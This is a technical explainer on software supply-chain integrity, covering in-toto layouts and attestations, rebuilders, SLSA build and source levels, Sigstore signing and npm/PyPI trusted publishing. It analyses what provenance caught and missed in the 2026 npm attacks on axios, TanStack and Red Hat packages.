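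| Incidents involving a key | Datadog | Debian rebuilders | Control Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keydnap, malicious PyPI package | detected | detected | detected |
| CCleaner, Red Hat | detected | detected | missed |
| NotPetya, Operation Red, KingSlayer | detected | missed | missed |
| All 30 incidents | 100% | 90% | 83% |

(It was unclear whether the NotPetya attackers had a key, so the paper assumes that they did.)

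The differences come mostly from the layouts. Control Plane's deployment had no thresholds, so one compromised build machine could have produced a valid release. Debian's required several rebuilders to agree, which would have exposed the tampered builds of CCleaner, a program for cleaning up Windows computers. The paper attributes Datadog's last three successes to a threshold in its packaging step, but the description of Datadog's steps doesn't mention one. The inspection is a more convincing explanation, since it would reject a wheel containing any code the developers hadn't tagged.

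These percentages are probably too high. They are the inventors' own estimates of how in-toto would have handled attacks on other people's software, and some of the incidents fit poorly. One was a break-in at Code Spaces, a company that stored source code, where developers lost their code, which checking a download can't prevent. Another was XcodeGhost, in which app developers unknowingly used an altered copy of Apple's programming tools. The attacker didn't need their keys, because an honest developer would have signed a link for the infected app. A layout would have caught this only if it had also specified the hashes of the tools or required a second build with clean ones. The paper says its analysis of attacks without stolen keys assumes uncompromised developer machines, but it still counts XcodeGhost as a success.

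in-toto can prevent some accidents as well as attacks. Microsoft once released unfinished versions of Windows by mistake. A layout that required a release engineer's signature could have stopped them from reaching users.

### Rebuilders as functionaries

Thresholds connect in-toto to reproducible builds. In Debian's deployment, the layout treated rebuilding a package as a step, and each rebuilder was a functionary for that step. Each rebuilder signed a link containing the hash of its result. The user's computer fetched these links and accepted the package only if at least k of n rebuilders had produced the same file.

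The program apt-transport-in-toto did this on users' computers whenever apt installed a package. Debian's *apt-transport-in-toto* page shows that Debian 11 and 12 included it, but Debian 13 (trixie) does not. Debian removed it from testing on 16 January 2025 and from unstable on 13 April 2026, according to *News for package apt-transport-in-toto*. In January 2026, a serious bug and its dependence on in-toto's main Python program were keeping it out of testing. That Python program had left testing in January 2025, and Debian's *in-toto* page still listed two release-critical bugs in March 2026.

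The newer program repro-threshold uses the same idea, checking rebuilders' results before apt installs a package. kpcyrd names apt-transport-in-toto as its forerunner and says that both programs read in-toto attestations. The attestations come from rebuilderd, which has signed them all with a long-term key and published the matching public key since the version announced in kpcyrd's *rebuilderd v0.25.0* (2025).

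Users of repro-threshold set their own threshold, so they don't need a layout from Debian, but their settings cover only the rebuild step. Layouts were also awkward to use with rebuilderd's records because, according to a bug report, its links gave the full path of a temporary folder for each package, when the file name alone would have allowed simpler rules.

### The attestation format

The in-toto project later designed a more general format for attestations. The original link was meant only to record the files that went into and came out of a step. An attestation can hold any information about a file, such as how it was built, which tests it passed or who reviewed the code.

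The outermost part is the envelope, which usually follows a standard called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). It contains the message (the payload), a label for the type of message, and one or more signatures. The signatures cover both the label and the message, so an attacker can't present one type of message as another.

Inside is the statement, which connects the information to particular files. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. A draft example from SLSA (2025) fills them in for sigstore, an npm package built on GitHub Actions:

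| Field | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| \_type | the version of the statement format |
| subject | the file sigstore-3.0.0.tgz and its SHA-512 hash |
| predicateType | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| predicate | the workflow that ran, the builder that ran it, a link to that run, and the exact source commit |

The subject is the file that the statement is about, and the predicate is the information about that file. The predicate type identifies the format of that information so that programs can read it. SLSA provenance is one predicate type. The project's maintainers have approved predicate types for a number of common uses, and people can propose others, according to the in-toto documentation.

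An early draft of the in-toto specification leaves the final decision about an attestation to a separate program called a policy engine, and sets no rules for that decision. The user's software first checks the signature and the file's hash, then passes the predicate and the signer's name to the policy engine, which decides whether they are good enough.

### Why attestations spread further than layouts

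In May 2019, the *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* by CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, listed only one public case study from a company, Datadog. The attestation format has since spread to far more projects. Steindler's *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* describes how these five package systems are replacing older PGP signatures with build attestations, which link a package to its source revision, build instructions and logs. These attestations also helped people respond to an attack on the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024. Google Cloud supports the format too, and its documentation for *Class InTotoStatement (2.95.0)* describes how to store a statement in an envelope.

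The main reason is probably that attestations are much less work for developers. To use a layout, Diana has to describe her whole release process, collect everyone's public keys, write rules for the files, and sign a new layout whenever something changes or the old one expires. Her users need her key and all the links. A build platform can create an attestation automatically for every project that uses it, and it needs no information about the project's other steps.

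Each attestation is also useful by itself. Someone investigating a suspicious package can look up its source commit even if nobody recorded the tests. The early in-toto documentation also sets the goal of letting a build platform or security scanner publish one set of attestations for everyone, which different programs can use for their own checks.

But without a layout, users don't know which attestations there should be. The layout provides the "guidance by the group creating the software" with which, according to version 1.0 of the original specification (in-toto, 2023), users can check whether someone was supposed to perform a step and whether the right person did it.

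Suppose Alice, Bob and Clara publish attestations in the new format but Diana doesn't write a layout. The attacker again replaces Bob's program with the copy whose hash is d05f, and Clara packs it. Erik's computer checks Clara's signature and the hash of foo.pkg, and both are correct. Clara's attestation may even list d05f as an input. But without a layout, Erik's computer has no instruction to fetch Bob's attestation and compare the hashes, so it installs the backdoor. If Bob's attestation is missing, Erik can't tell whether someone skipped a step or Bob never publishes attestations.

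Erik could write his own policy to restore these checks. In SLSA's draft example, a program called gittuf attests that the source code meets certain requirements. The build provenance records the exact commit that GitHub Actions used, so a policy can require both to refer to the same code. But Erik would have to find out how each project makes its releases and which keys it uses, and update his policy whenever that changes. Diana knows this for her own project, and with a layout she would only have to write it down once for all her users.

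## SLSA levels and build provenance

Even if Erik refused every package that lacks a signed record from a build platform, he would still have to decide how much to trust each record. Whoever controls the part of the platform that writes the record can put anything in it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") grades builds by how hard their records are to forge. It recommends in-toto's format for the signed statements and specifies what they must contain.

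SLSA's first draft came out in June 2021 with a single scale of four levels for both source code and builds. Its developers drew on Google's experience of introducing security controls for its own software. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, now runs the project. In March 2023, Lodato and Wheeler (2023), in *Draft Version 1.0 of SLSA Open for Comments*, asked for final comments on a revised version. (This is the same Wheeler who tested compilers for hidden backdoors.)

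Version 1.0 followed in April. It introduced separate tracks, each with its own levels, because SLSA's developers had found the combined levels cumbersome to adopt. At first, the only track was Build. Version 1.2, released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a Source track and is still the current version.

A SLSA level applies to one package, not to the libraries that went into it. Otherwise no project could reach Level 3 until every library and compiler it depends on, directly or indirectly, had also reached it.

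### Build levels 0 to 3

SLSA's *Build* page sets out the four levels, of which Level 0 means only that a package meets none of the others.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against | Whom users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Everyone who handles the package |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes | Everyone who handles the package |
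| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the record | Tampering after the build | The platform, and anyone who can run code in its builds |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and protects the signing key from them | Tampering during the build from outside the project's own build process | The platform and its administrators |

(At every level, users also have to trust the source code and the libraries.)

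Anyone can forge a Level 1 record, but a genuine one can still reveal errors. For example, if a maintainer accidentally built a release from a commit that existed only on their laptop, the record would name a commit missing from the public repository.

At Level 2, a service such as GitHub Actions has to run the build and generate the record itself. If someone with a stolen password later replaces the finished file, the new file's hash won't match the record. But SLSA sets no minimum strength for the platform's defences against the project's own build steps, because Level 2 is mainly meant to deter people who could lose their jobs or face prosecution.

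SLSA recommends Level 3 for most releases. The platform has to guarantee, among other things, that:

- the build steps can't reach the key that signs the record
- two builds running at the same time can't affect each other
- every build starts in a new environment
- one build can't plant false files in a cache that another build uses.

A new environment for each build would have removed the malicious program from SolarWinds' build server, unless the attackers also controlled the system that creates the environments. SLSA Level 3 explicitly does not cover malicious administrators or attackers who control that system.

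Level 3 doesn't stop a project from running a risky build either. A build script can download a program from a website and run it. If that program adds a backdoor to the output file, the platform will still sign an accurate record of the build.

Even at Level 3, the build steps may supply the hash of the finished file. Having the platform compute the hash instead would make little difference, because a build can always download a file from somewhere else and present it as its own output, and the platform's hash of that file would still be correct.

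### The Source track

The Build track would not have stopped the malicious changes to PHP or SushiSwap, because a platform builds whatever source code it receives. The Source track therefore grades how a project controls changes to its code. Level 1 requires version control. According to SLSA's *What's new* page, Level 2 covers history and provenance, showing how each revision came about, and Level 3 covers continuously enforcing technical controls. A project might require, for instance, that every change pass its tests before it enters the main branch. Level 4 requires two trusted people to review each change.

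Two-person review could have caught the contractor at SushiSwap, who added the malicious change alone. It would also have made the xz attack harder, though the attacker might have found a careless second reviewer. A project with a single maintainer can't reach Level 4.

The xz attacker also depended on code that was in the release archives but not in the Git repository. SLSA treats such an archive as a built package, even though it contains source code. If a Level 3 platform had packed the archive from the repository, the attacker would have had to put that code, or a script that created it, where other people could see it.

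### A provenance record, field by field

Suppose GitHub Actions builds version 2.1.0 of my-package from the repository good/my-package. A shortened provenance record, with invented hashes, might look like this:

    subject
        name:                  my-package-2.1.0.tgz
        sha512:                9c41...
    buildDefinition
        buildType:             GitHub Actions workflow, version 1
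        externalParameters
            repository:        good/my-package
            ref:               refs/tags/v2.1.0
            path:              .github/workflows/release.yml
        resolvedDependencies
            good/my-package:   commit 4e7a...
    runDetails
        builder.id:            GitHub-hosted runner
        invocationId:          run 1187, attempt 1

The subject is the finished file and its hash, as in any in-toto statement.

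The external parameters are the choices made by whoever started the build. In this build, they are the repository, the tag and the workflow file, which lists the commands to run. The build type defines how software should interpret these parameters, because another platform might use different names or settings.

The resolved dependencies are the files that the build fetched, including the source code, which is identified by its exact commit. This matters because a maintainer can later move the tag v2.1.0 to another commit, but can't change the contents of commit 4e7a without changing its hash.

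The list of dependencies in a provenance record is often incomplete. SLSA requires only a best effort, even at Level 3, so the record may leave out the compiler and every library. A user who learns that a library was malicious on a particular day may not be able to tell from the record whether the build used it. A draft Dependency track, described on SLSA's page of current work, would add a signed record for each library a project uses.

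The recorded commit can also be misleading, as it was for freezegun, because GitHub records the commit that triggered the workflow, not any later one that the release script makes. Solarin and colleagues found 185 causes of mismatches, 11 of which were a difference between the commit they rebuilt and the one that had produced the package.

The builder ID identifies the platform that users have to trust. The invocation ID identifies the particular run, so an investigator can look up its logs.

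### Signing without a long-lived key

If a project signs its releases with the same private key for years, the developers have to keep it secret, replace it if it leaks, and tell every user about the replacement. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures, which work this way, in May 2023. Most registries that offer provenance instead use Sigstore, an open-source project that also runs a free public signing service. A build on GitHub Actions signs its record like this:

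1. The build job creates a new pair of keys and asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short message, signed by GitHub, that names the job's repository, workflow and commit.
2. The job sends the token and its public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token. It then issues a certificate that links the public key to that workflow and includes the details from the token.
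4. The job signs the provenance record with the private key and throws the key away.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and the time.

The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to DevToCash's *Cosign Keyless Signing in GitHub Actions* (2026). If Erik installs the package a year later, the certificate will have expired, but the time in the log shows that the job signed the record while the certificate was valid. The log also lets the developers of my-package watch for signatures they didn't expect. If someone obtained a false certificate from Fulcio in the project's name, its use would show up in the public log.

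The method removes the need to guard a key, but users have to trust GitHub to issue accurate tokens and Sigstore to check them. An attacker who can run code in a job that is allowed to request tokens can generate a new key there and obtain a genuine certificate for it.

Level 3 requires signing to happen where the build steps can't interfere with it. When npm introduced provenance in 2023, SLSA's blog put it at Level 2. The developer songmu (2026) explains in *GitHub Actions上で証明書を付与するサプライチェーン構築* that projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 fairly easily by moving the build into a separate, reusable workflow. The project's main workflow can start the reusable one and pass it certain settings, but can't insert commands. The certificate names the reusable workflow, so users can check that the project used it.

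### Trusted publishing

A registry can use the same identity tokens to decide who may upload a package. Developers who automate their releases used to store a password-like API token on the build platform, and anyone who stole it could publish new versions until someone revoked it. With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells PyPI once which workflow may publish the package. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) gives the example of release.yml in the repository example/example. When that workflow runs, it presents its identity token, and PyPI gives it temporary permission to upload.

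PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm made it generally available in July 2025 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Both now produce attestations by default for projects that use trusted publishing with GitHub Actions. npm's attestation is SLSA build provenance, and the registry adds a second signed statement that it published the file. PyPI's is normally a publish attestation, which records which trusted publisher uploaded the file. Its certificate identifies the repository and commit, but the statement doesn't describe the build. For example, a recent release of pip, Python's package installer, has only a publish attestation.

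A project can also use trusted publishing without getting provenance. npm has accepted uploads from the build service CircleCI since April 2026, but it still produces provenance only for GitHub Actions and GitLab.

npm originally identified a trusted repository by its name and not by its permanent ID number. That is risky because a project can rename or delete its repository, and someone else may then be able to register the old name. After a security report called SlugFest drew attention to this, npm began cancelling any new trusted publishing setup that nobody had validated within 48 hours.

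Trusted publishing protects a package from a stolen API token only if the maintainer deletes the old tokens. Because the workflow's identity is the credential, an attacker who takes over the workflow can publish whatever they like.

### Comparing the record with expectations

Before Erik's computer can judge a provenance record, it needs a list of the build platforms he trusts and the highest level he trusts each one to. A platform may claim Level 3, but Erik may not be convinced and may list it at Level 2. SLSA's recommended check then goes roughly as follows:

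1. Check that the signature comes from a platform on the list.
2. Compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the subject.
3. Look up the platform's level.
4. Compare the platform, source repository, build type and external parameters with the values expected for this package.

The last step catches a build from the wrong repository, such as evilfork/my-package. An attacker could add a backdoor to that copy, build it on GitHub Actions with the same Level 3 workflow, and upload it to npm as my-package with a stolen token. The package would pass the first three steps, so a computer that checked only for valid provenance would install it.

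A provenance check must compare the provenance with a value that the attacker couldn't choose. npm requires the repository in the provenance to match the one in package.json, a file inside the package. This catches careless errors, but an attacker who uploads a malicious package can also edit package.json.

The other parameters matter for the same reason. An attacker who can start builds but can't change the main branch might build from an unreviewed branch of the right repository, or turn on an option that skips a safety feature. SLSA recommends that software reject any parameter it doesn't recognise.

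Erik can get his expectations in several ways. The project can publish them, though he then needs to know that an attacker hasn't changed them. In Go, a package's name is the address of its repository, so a user specifies the source by asking for the package. The simplest method is trust on first use, where his computer accepts the first version it receives and warns him if a later one comes from a different repository or platform. This doesn't protect him if the first version was malicious.

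Such a warning would have caught part of the attack on the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024. The attacker first got malicious code into the project's release workflow, which published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with valid attestations. Both versions came from the right repository and workflow, so they would have passed all four steps. The attacker later used a stolen API token to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which had no attestations. A computer with a record of the earlier versions could have blocked these two. For the first two, the attestations were useful only afterwards, when investigators used them to find the build logs.

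In early 2026, the usual installers for npm and PyPI packages did not make this comparison. Some of this checking now happens on PyPI's website. Nesbitt (2026) reports that PyPI added a Security tab in November that warns visitors if a release has incomplete provenance, or if the provenance has changed or disappeared since earlier releases. PyPI also marks files added more than 14 days after the original release.

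The design of that tab followed interviews with developers, security researchers and users. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that they couldn't tell from a status indicator alone what an attestation demonstrates. Most users also cared more about whether a package was useful than whether it was secure. That suggests warnings on a web page will reach only a minority. Most installations also happen without anyone opening the page, so a check inside the installer would protect many more people.

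### Verification summaries

Even a motivated user would struggle to maintain expectations for hundreds of packages. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) describes this problem for the container images the project distributes. Few people check the provenance of these images, which requires knowing who builds each image, which identity signs the record, and which platform and repository the record should list.

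A verification summary attestation lets someone else check a file's provenance once for everybody. The verifier checks the provenance against its own expectations and signs a short statement with the file's hash, the policy it applied, the result and the SLSA level. Erik's computer then only has to check that the hash matches, the result is a pass, and a verifier he trusts signed the statement.

A company can use a summary to vouch for closed-source software without revealing the names of its internal repositories. Summaries also save users from rechecking the whole history of each library they depend on.

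However, Erik has to trust the verifier's judgement. If Kubernetes listed the wrong repository for an image, he would receive a valid summary for the wrong software. He could catch the mistake by checking the original provenance, if it is public.

### How many packages have provenance

Few packages have any provenance to check. In 2026, Solarin and colleagues found provenance for the latest release of between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. RubyGems had only 1,799 such packages, and Crates.io had 5,206, based on records of trusted publishing. These percentages count all packages equally, including the many that are abandoned, so the share of downloads with provenance may be considerably higher.

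The figures are low partly because a package gets provenance only when someone publishes a new version, and partly because the automatic methods are recent. RubyGems began creating attestations automatically in April 2026, and only on GitHub Actions. npm's provenance requires a public repository and a cloud machine from GitHub or GitLab, so a developer who publishes from a laptop can't have it. SLSA itself may also be too complicated. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that found the main obstacles were complex implementation and unclear communication.

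### Why SLSA does not require reproducible builds

A package can reach Build Level 3 even if its build produces different output every time. The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level that included reproducible builds, a complete list of dependencies, and builds that use nothing outside that list. Version 1.0 dropped this level, though SLSA's developers may bring parts of it back.

The SLSA documentation gives three reasons for not requiring reproducible builds. Some builds are very hard to make reproducible. Owners of closed-source software would have to show their code to outsiders or pay for several separate build systems. Rebuilders also might not be as independent as they look, since a flaw in software they all run could let an attacker take over all of them.

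The developers also think it is more efficient to trust a few platforms than thousands of individual maintainers. Experts can examine GitHub Actions once, and computers can then check the records of every package built there. Making packages reproducible takes separate work on each one, and Debian has fixed thousands of bugs in the process.

The main argument against this choice is that it concentrates trust in one place. An attacker who controlled GitHub's signing system could produce a false Level 3 record for any project that builds there, and the record would pass every check. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, calls hosted platforms an attractive target and says that cloud providers are "not immune to compromise". The draft would have the platform check the system image that each build starts from and use hardware to measure whether anyone has tampered with the machine.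 But it would still assume full trust in the software that comes with the image.

The objection about rebuilders that share a flaw applies even more strongly to a single platform. An attacker has to compromise every rebuilder to avoid a mismatch, but can forge a platform's records by compromising that platform alone. Users can also do little to test a platform themselves. Under SLSA, platforms should be certified regularly, but in one of its examples the platform's own developers certify it.

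Another practical advantage of rebuilders is that they don't need the author's cooperation. Solarin and colleagues' program verified 27% to 65% of the unattested packages it sampled. That is far more than the 2.0% to 6.6% of packages that have provenance, even allowing for the many left out because they had no link to a repository.

SLSA allows a rebuild to replace trust in the original platform. A Level 2 record may come from a later, reproducible build, much as Google's OSS Rebuild signs attestations for packages that other people built. Two independent platforms can also meet SLSA's requirements by building the same package and confirming each other's records.

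For a package that builds reproducibly, like most of Debian's, a second build is better evidence than a provenance record from one build platform. Provenance is more useful for a package that nobody can yet rebuild exactly, such as a Python wheel with compiled code, and for finding the commit and logs when something goes wrong. A project that can offer both reproducible builds and provenance has good reason to, because a rebuilder needs to know which commit to build.

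## What provenance caught and missed in the 2026 npm attacks

In the spring of 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, TanStack and a group of Red Hat packages on npm. All three projects had been publishing packages with provenance. The malicious axios versions lacked it, a warning sign that npm did not act on. The malicious TanStack and Red Hat packages had valid provenance attestations.

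### A hijacked account at axios

JavaScript programs use axios to send requests to web servers. *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Simon Willison, 2026) put the package's downloads at 101 million a week.

Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer, explained in the project's *Post Mortem* how the attacker got in. Someone posing as a company founder invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting, where Saayman saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. The update Saayman installed was a remote-control program that gave the attacker access to Saayman's npm account.

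On 31 March the attacker published axios versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Datadog Security Labs, in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), found that 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0 and that the only meaningful change was an added dependency. axios never used this package, but npm installed it along with axios, and the package's install script downloaded malware. npm removed both axios versions after about three hours.

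Signs of the takeover were visible in npm's public records. Version 1.14.0 had come from a GitHub Actions workflow through trusted publishing, but version 1.14.1 came directly from Saayman's account, which now had a different email address. Willison also pointed out that neither malicious version had a matching release on GitHub.

The attacker published 1.14.1 without going through the pipeline, so npm's records show no provenance for it. This contradicts the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, which argued that provenance would not have helped because the attacker had taken over the real maintainer's session and the attestation would have named the right person. But the attacker also controlled Saayman's GitHub account, and used it to delete bug reports about the attack, so they may have been able to release through the pipeline too. The newsletter's argument fits the later attack on Red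 Hat better.

The missing provenance was a weaker warning sign for 0.30.4. Saayman said the project had set up trusted publishing only for 1.x and still used a long-lived token to publish 0.x. A 0.x release without provenance would not have looked odd to a user who knew this.

npm still accepted the older publishing methods, so trusted publishing did not block the uploads. npm recommends that maintainers disallow tokens, though an attacker who controls a maintainer's computer might still publish by hand. The axios project now asks users, in its *Security policy*, to treat a recent version with a missing or invalid attestation as a possible attack.

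### TanStack's own release pipeline

TanStack is a collection of libraries for building web applications. On 11 May, in about six minutes, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages. Tanner Linsley described the attack the same day in TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026). The attacker had not stolen an npm token, and did not need permission to change the project's code. In outline, the attack went like this:

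1. The attacker proposed a change to the code, as anyone can. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built the proposal to measure its effect on file sizes, which meant running the attacker's code.
2. That code put altered files in a cache of downloaded packages, which the project's workflows shared to save time.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them.
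4. The attacker's code took the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to upload packages to npm.

The token was genuine, so the packages got valid attestations, which listed the right repository, the release workflow and the main branch. Erik could have checked all three against what he expected and found nothing wrong.

The malware broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step and failed, but the attacker's code had already uploaded the packages. Linsley considers it lucky that the tests broke, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first upload.

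The malware stole credentials from computers that installed the packages and used those credentials to infect other people's packages. SLSA puts the total at more than 170 infected packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders had reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

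### A throwaway branch at Red Hat

The attack on Red Hat began with a malicious add-on for the code editor VS Code. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attacker used it to take over a GitHub account, and on 29 May began using that account to add malicious code to the company's repositories. Malicious versions of 32 packages appeared on npm on 1 June. They were parts of the web interface for one of Red Hat's services, and the company found no product that contained them.

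Red Hat had protected the main branch of its code, so nobody could change it without a review. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the stolen account could still create new branches. On each one, the attacker put a rewritten release workflow with the same file name as the real one. npm accepted the uploads because it checks which repository and workflow file they come from, but not which branch. The attacker deleted the branches almost immediately, some after about a second.

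The provenance recorded all of this correctly. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* compares the attestations for two versions of the patch-client package. Both list the same repository and workflow file, but the clean version, 4.0.3, came from the main branch, while the malicious 4.0.4 came from the branch oidc-4d5900f3. Anyone who expected releases to come from main could have rejected 4.0.4. But SafeDep notes that npm's command for checking attestations reported the malicious versions as verified.

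Maintainers can limit publishing to certain branches with a GitHub environment, a set of rules that GitHub applies before it runs a job. The trusted publishing forms on npm and PyPI have an optional field for the environment's name but no field for a branch. BoostSecurity Labs infers that Red Hat had not required an environment, because uploads from any branch succeeded.

The attestations were more useful to investigators because they remain in Sigstore's public log. After the attacker had deleted the branches and npm had removed the packages, researchers could still see which branch and commit each malicious version came from.

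### What a rebuild would have shown

The last row of the table assumes that the rebuilder starts with a clean machine and uses the registry's standard build command.

| | axios | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was provenance present? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did it match expectations? | No for 1.14.1, because earlier 1.x releases had it; unclear for 0.30.4 | Yes | The repository and workflow matched, but the branch did not |
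| Did npm enforce a check? | No, it also accepted uploads without provenance | Yes, but the attacker's upload passed | Yes, but the check ignored the branch |
| Would a rebuild have differed? | Yes, though the release named no source commit | Yes | Yes |

A rebuilder checking axios 1.14.1 would have had to guess which commit to build. The obvious choice was the source of 1.14.0, and a build from it would have lacked the dependency added in 1.14.1. A lenient comparison might have ignored the dependency list and missed the only important change.

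The difference between the published and rebuilt packages would have been plainer at TanStack. Its security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) in the OSV database, describes a file of about 2.3 MB that the attacker added to each package, along with a new entry in the list of optional packages. Neither was in the commit recorded in the provenance. A rebuilder's machine would not have used TanStack's cache, so it would have produced packages without either addition.

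Whether a rebuild would have caught the Red Hat attack depends on which build instructions the rebuilder follows. SafeDep found that the attacker's workflow downloaded the existing clean packages, added the malware and uploaded them again, without building anything from source. A program like Solarin and colleagues', which runs the standard build command, would have produced packages without the malware. But a rebuilder who repeated the recorded workflow would have run the attacker's code and might have ended up with the same malicious package.

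A rebuild also has to finish before people install the package, and outside researchers found the TanStack malware within half an hour. Many clean npm packages don't match when rebuilt, so a mismatch would be a much stronger warning for a package whose earlier versions had all matched.

### Did the attackers defeat Level 3?

Several reports said the malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, which requires the platform to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing signing keys. If so, the highest level of the Build track failed against an attacker who had no special access to the project.

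The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, which doesn't require this isolation. Level 3 rules out three things that happened at TanStack. One build put false files in a cache that another build used, code inside the build reached the signing credentials, and an earlier build influenced a later one. SLSA concludes that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked the attack.

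SLSA is right to rate npm's provenance at Level 2. It gave that rating, and set its rule against poisoned caches, before the attack. But confusion about the level is understandable, because npm's attestations use a format called "SLSA provenance, version 1", and users have to work out the level from what they know about the platform.

The claim that Level 3 would have blocked the attack is harder to assess, because it is partly true by definition. Any platform where the attack worked would fail the Level 3 requirements. A developer would want to know whether any platform available in May met those requirements.

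On GitHub, that would have meant using a separate, reusable workflow. But according to Linsley, GitHub let workflows that ran outsiders' code write to the same cache as the release workflow. If a reusable workflow had loaded packages from that cache, it would probably have loaded the attacker's files too, so it would have been safe only if its author had avoided the cache. According to SLSA, this route to Level 3 moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the reusable workflow.

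Keeping the signing credentials away from the build would not have been enough either. The attacker could still have used altered files from the cache to add malware to the packages during the build, and the platform would then have signed a provenance record for them. Isolating the cache would have kept the attacker's code out of the build.

GitHub's later changes support SLSA's diagnosis. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub says that in June it stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache that other workflows use. It also changed its standard tool for fetching code to refuse outsiders' code by default in the situations attackers exploit most. Either change would probably have stopped the attack, even if TanStack had not known about SLSA. TanStack has also turned off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

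Level 3 would have helped Red Hat less. The attacker there could write workflows, so they could have called a Level 3 builder from the throwaway branch. Level 3 makes records very hard to forge, but the attacker didn't need to forge one. A genuine record would have named that branch, and someone would still have had to notice the name to detect the attack.

### Accurate records of unintended code

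In its reply, SLSA also admits that provenance at any level can't show that the code that ran was what the developers intended. It writes that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no policy on the resulting attestation can undo the damage.

SLSA calls the TanStack attestations accurate, which is true only in a narrow sense. The commit, workflow and run they listed were real, but the commit did not contain the malware and the workflow's publishing step had never run. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the attestations that the workflow had built the package from that commit. They established only that the upload had used that run's identity.

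SLSA suggests that projects also watch for packages published by workflow runs that failed. Both runs that published TanStack malware had failed, so an alert could have gone out within minutes. But this check works only if the attacker breaks the tests, which a more careful attacker may avoid doing.

SLSA's Source track provides for a signed record of how the source changed, which would have been more useful at Red Hat. A policy that accepted only reviewed commits would have rejected the ones on the throwaway branches. This approach would not have helped at TanStack, where the listed commit was legitimate.

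The 2024 xz backdoor shows the same limit when the source is malicious. The xz release archives contained code that was missing from the project's repository. Provenance or a matching rebuild for a package made from those archives would have confirmed only that the package came from the attacker's files.

### Which checks would have stopped them

pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has an optional setting that compares a new version with earlier ones. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that it refuses a version with weaker evidence of who published it, for example if earlier versions came from a trusted publisher and the new one did not. This would have blocked axios 1.14.1. It would have let the TanStack and Red Hat packages through, because their evidence was as strong as before.

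The setting can also block genuine releases. *Trust policy downgrades*, from the documentation for aube, a tool with a similar check, lists innocent reasons for a downgrade, such as a maintainer publishing by hand or a project automating only some of its version lines. axios had automated only some of its version lines, so a strict check might have rejected its genuine 0.x releases too.

npm introduced staged publishing in May. A workflow uploads a new version, but npm makes it public only after a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. BoostSecurity Labs thinks this would have stopped the Red Hat attack. It would probably have stopped the TanStack one as well, since the maintainers would have been surprised to find 84 versions waiting for approval. It offers less protection if the attacker controls a maintainer's computer, as at axios.

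axios adopted staged publishing with version 1.17.0 on 1 June, according to its *Changelog*. Many other projects may not, because it is still optional. Trusted publishing setups created since 3 September 2026 allow staged publishing by default, but maintainers can choose to allow direct publishing too, and older setups work as before.

Another of npm's changes would have blocked the axios upload. Since June, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or logs in with a recovery code. The axios attacker had changed the email address before publishing, but an attacker who knows the rule can publish without changing the address.

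Waiting to install new versions might have protected more people than any provenance check. People discovered all three attacks within hours, and pnpm now installs only versions that are at least a day old by default. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports disagreement about the two approaches. A delay works only if someone else finds the malware in time, and it can hold up urgent fixes. GitHub's tool for updating packages therefore waits three days before proposing ordinary updates but proposes security updates immediately.

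All three attacks also relied on npm running scripts during installation. npm version 12 turns these scripts off by default, which would have stopped the malware in axios and TanStack from starting automatically. This change would have only partly protected against the Red Hat packages, because the attacker had replaced the main file of patch-client with malware, which could still have run when a program loaded the package.

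## Why repeating a training run gives different weights

Rebuilding the TanStack packages on a clean machine would have exposed the malware, because an honest rebuild comes close to the published package. But two people who train the same neural network on the same data, with the same code and settings, usually end up with different weights even if neither makes a mistake, mainly because of the way computers add numbers.

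### Rounding makes the order matter

On paper, it makes no difference in which order you add three numbers. In 32-bit floating point, a standard computer format for numbers with a fractional part, it can:

    (100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1  =  0 + 1                      =  1
    100,000,000 + (-100,000,000 + 1) =  100,000,000 - 100,000,000  =  0

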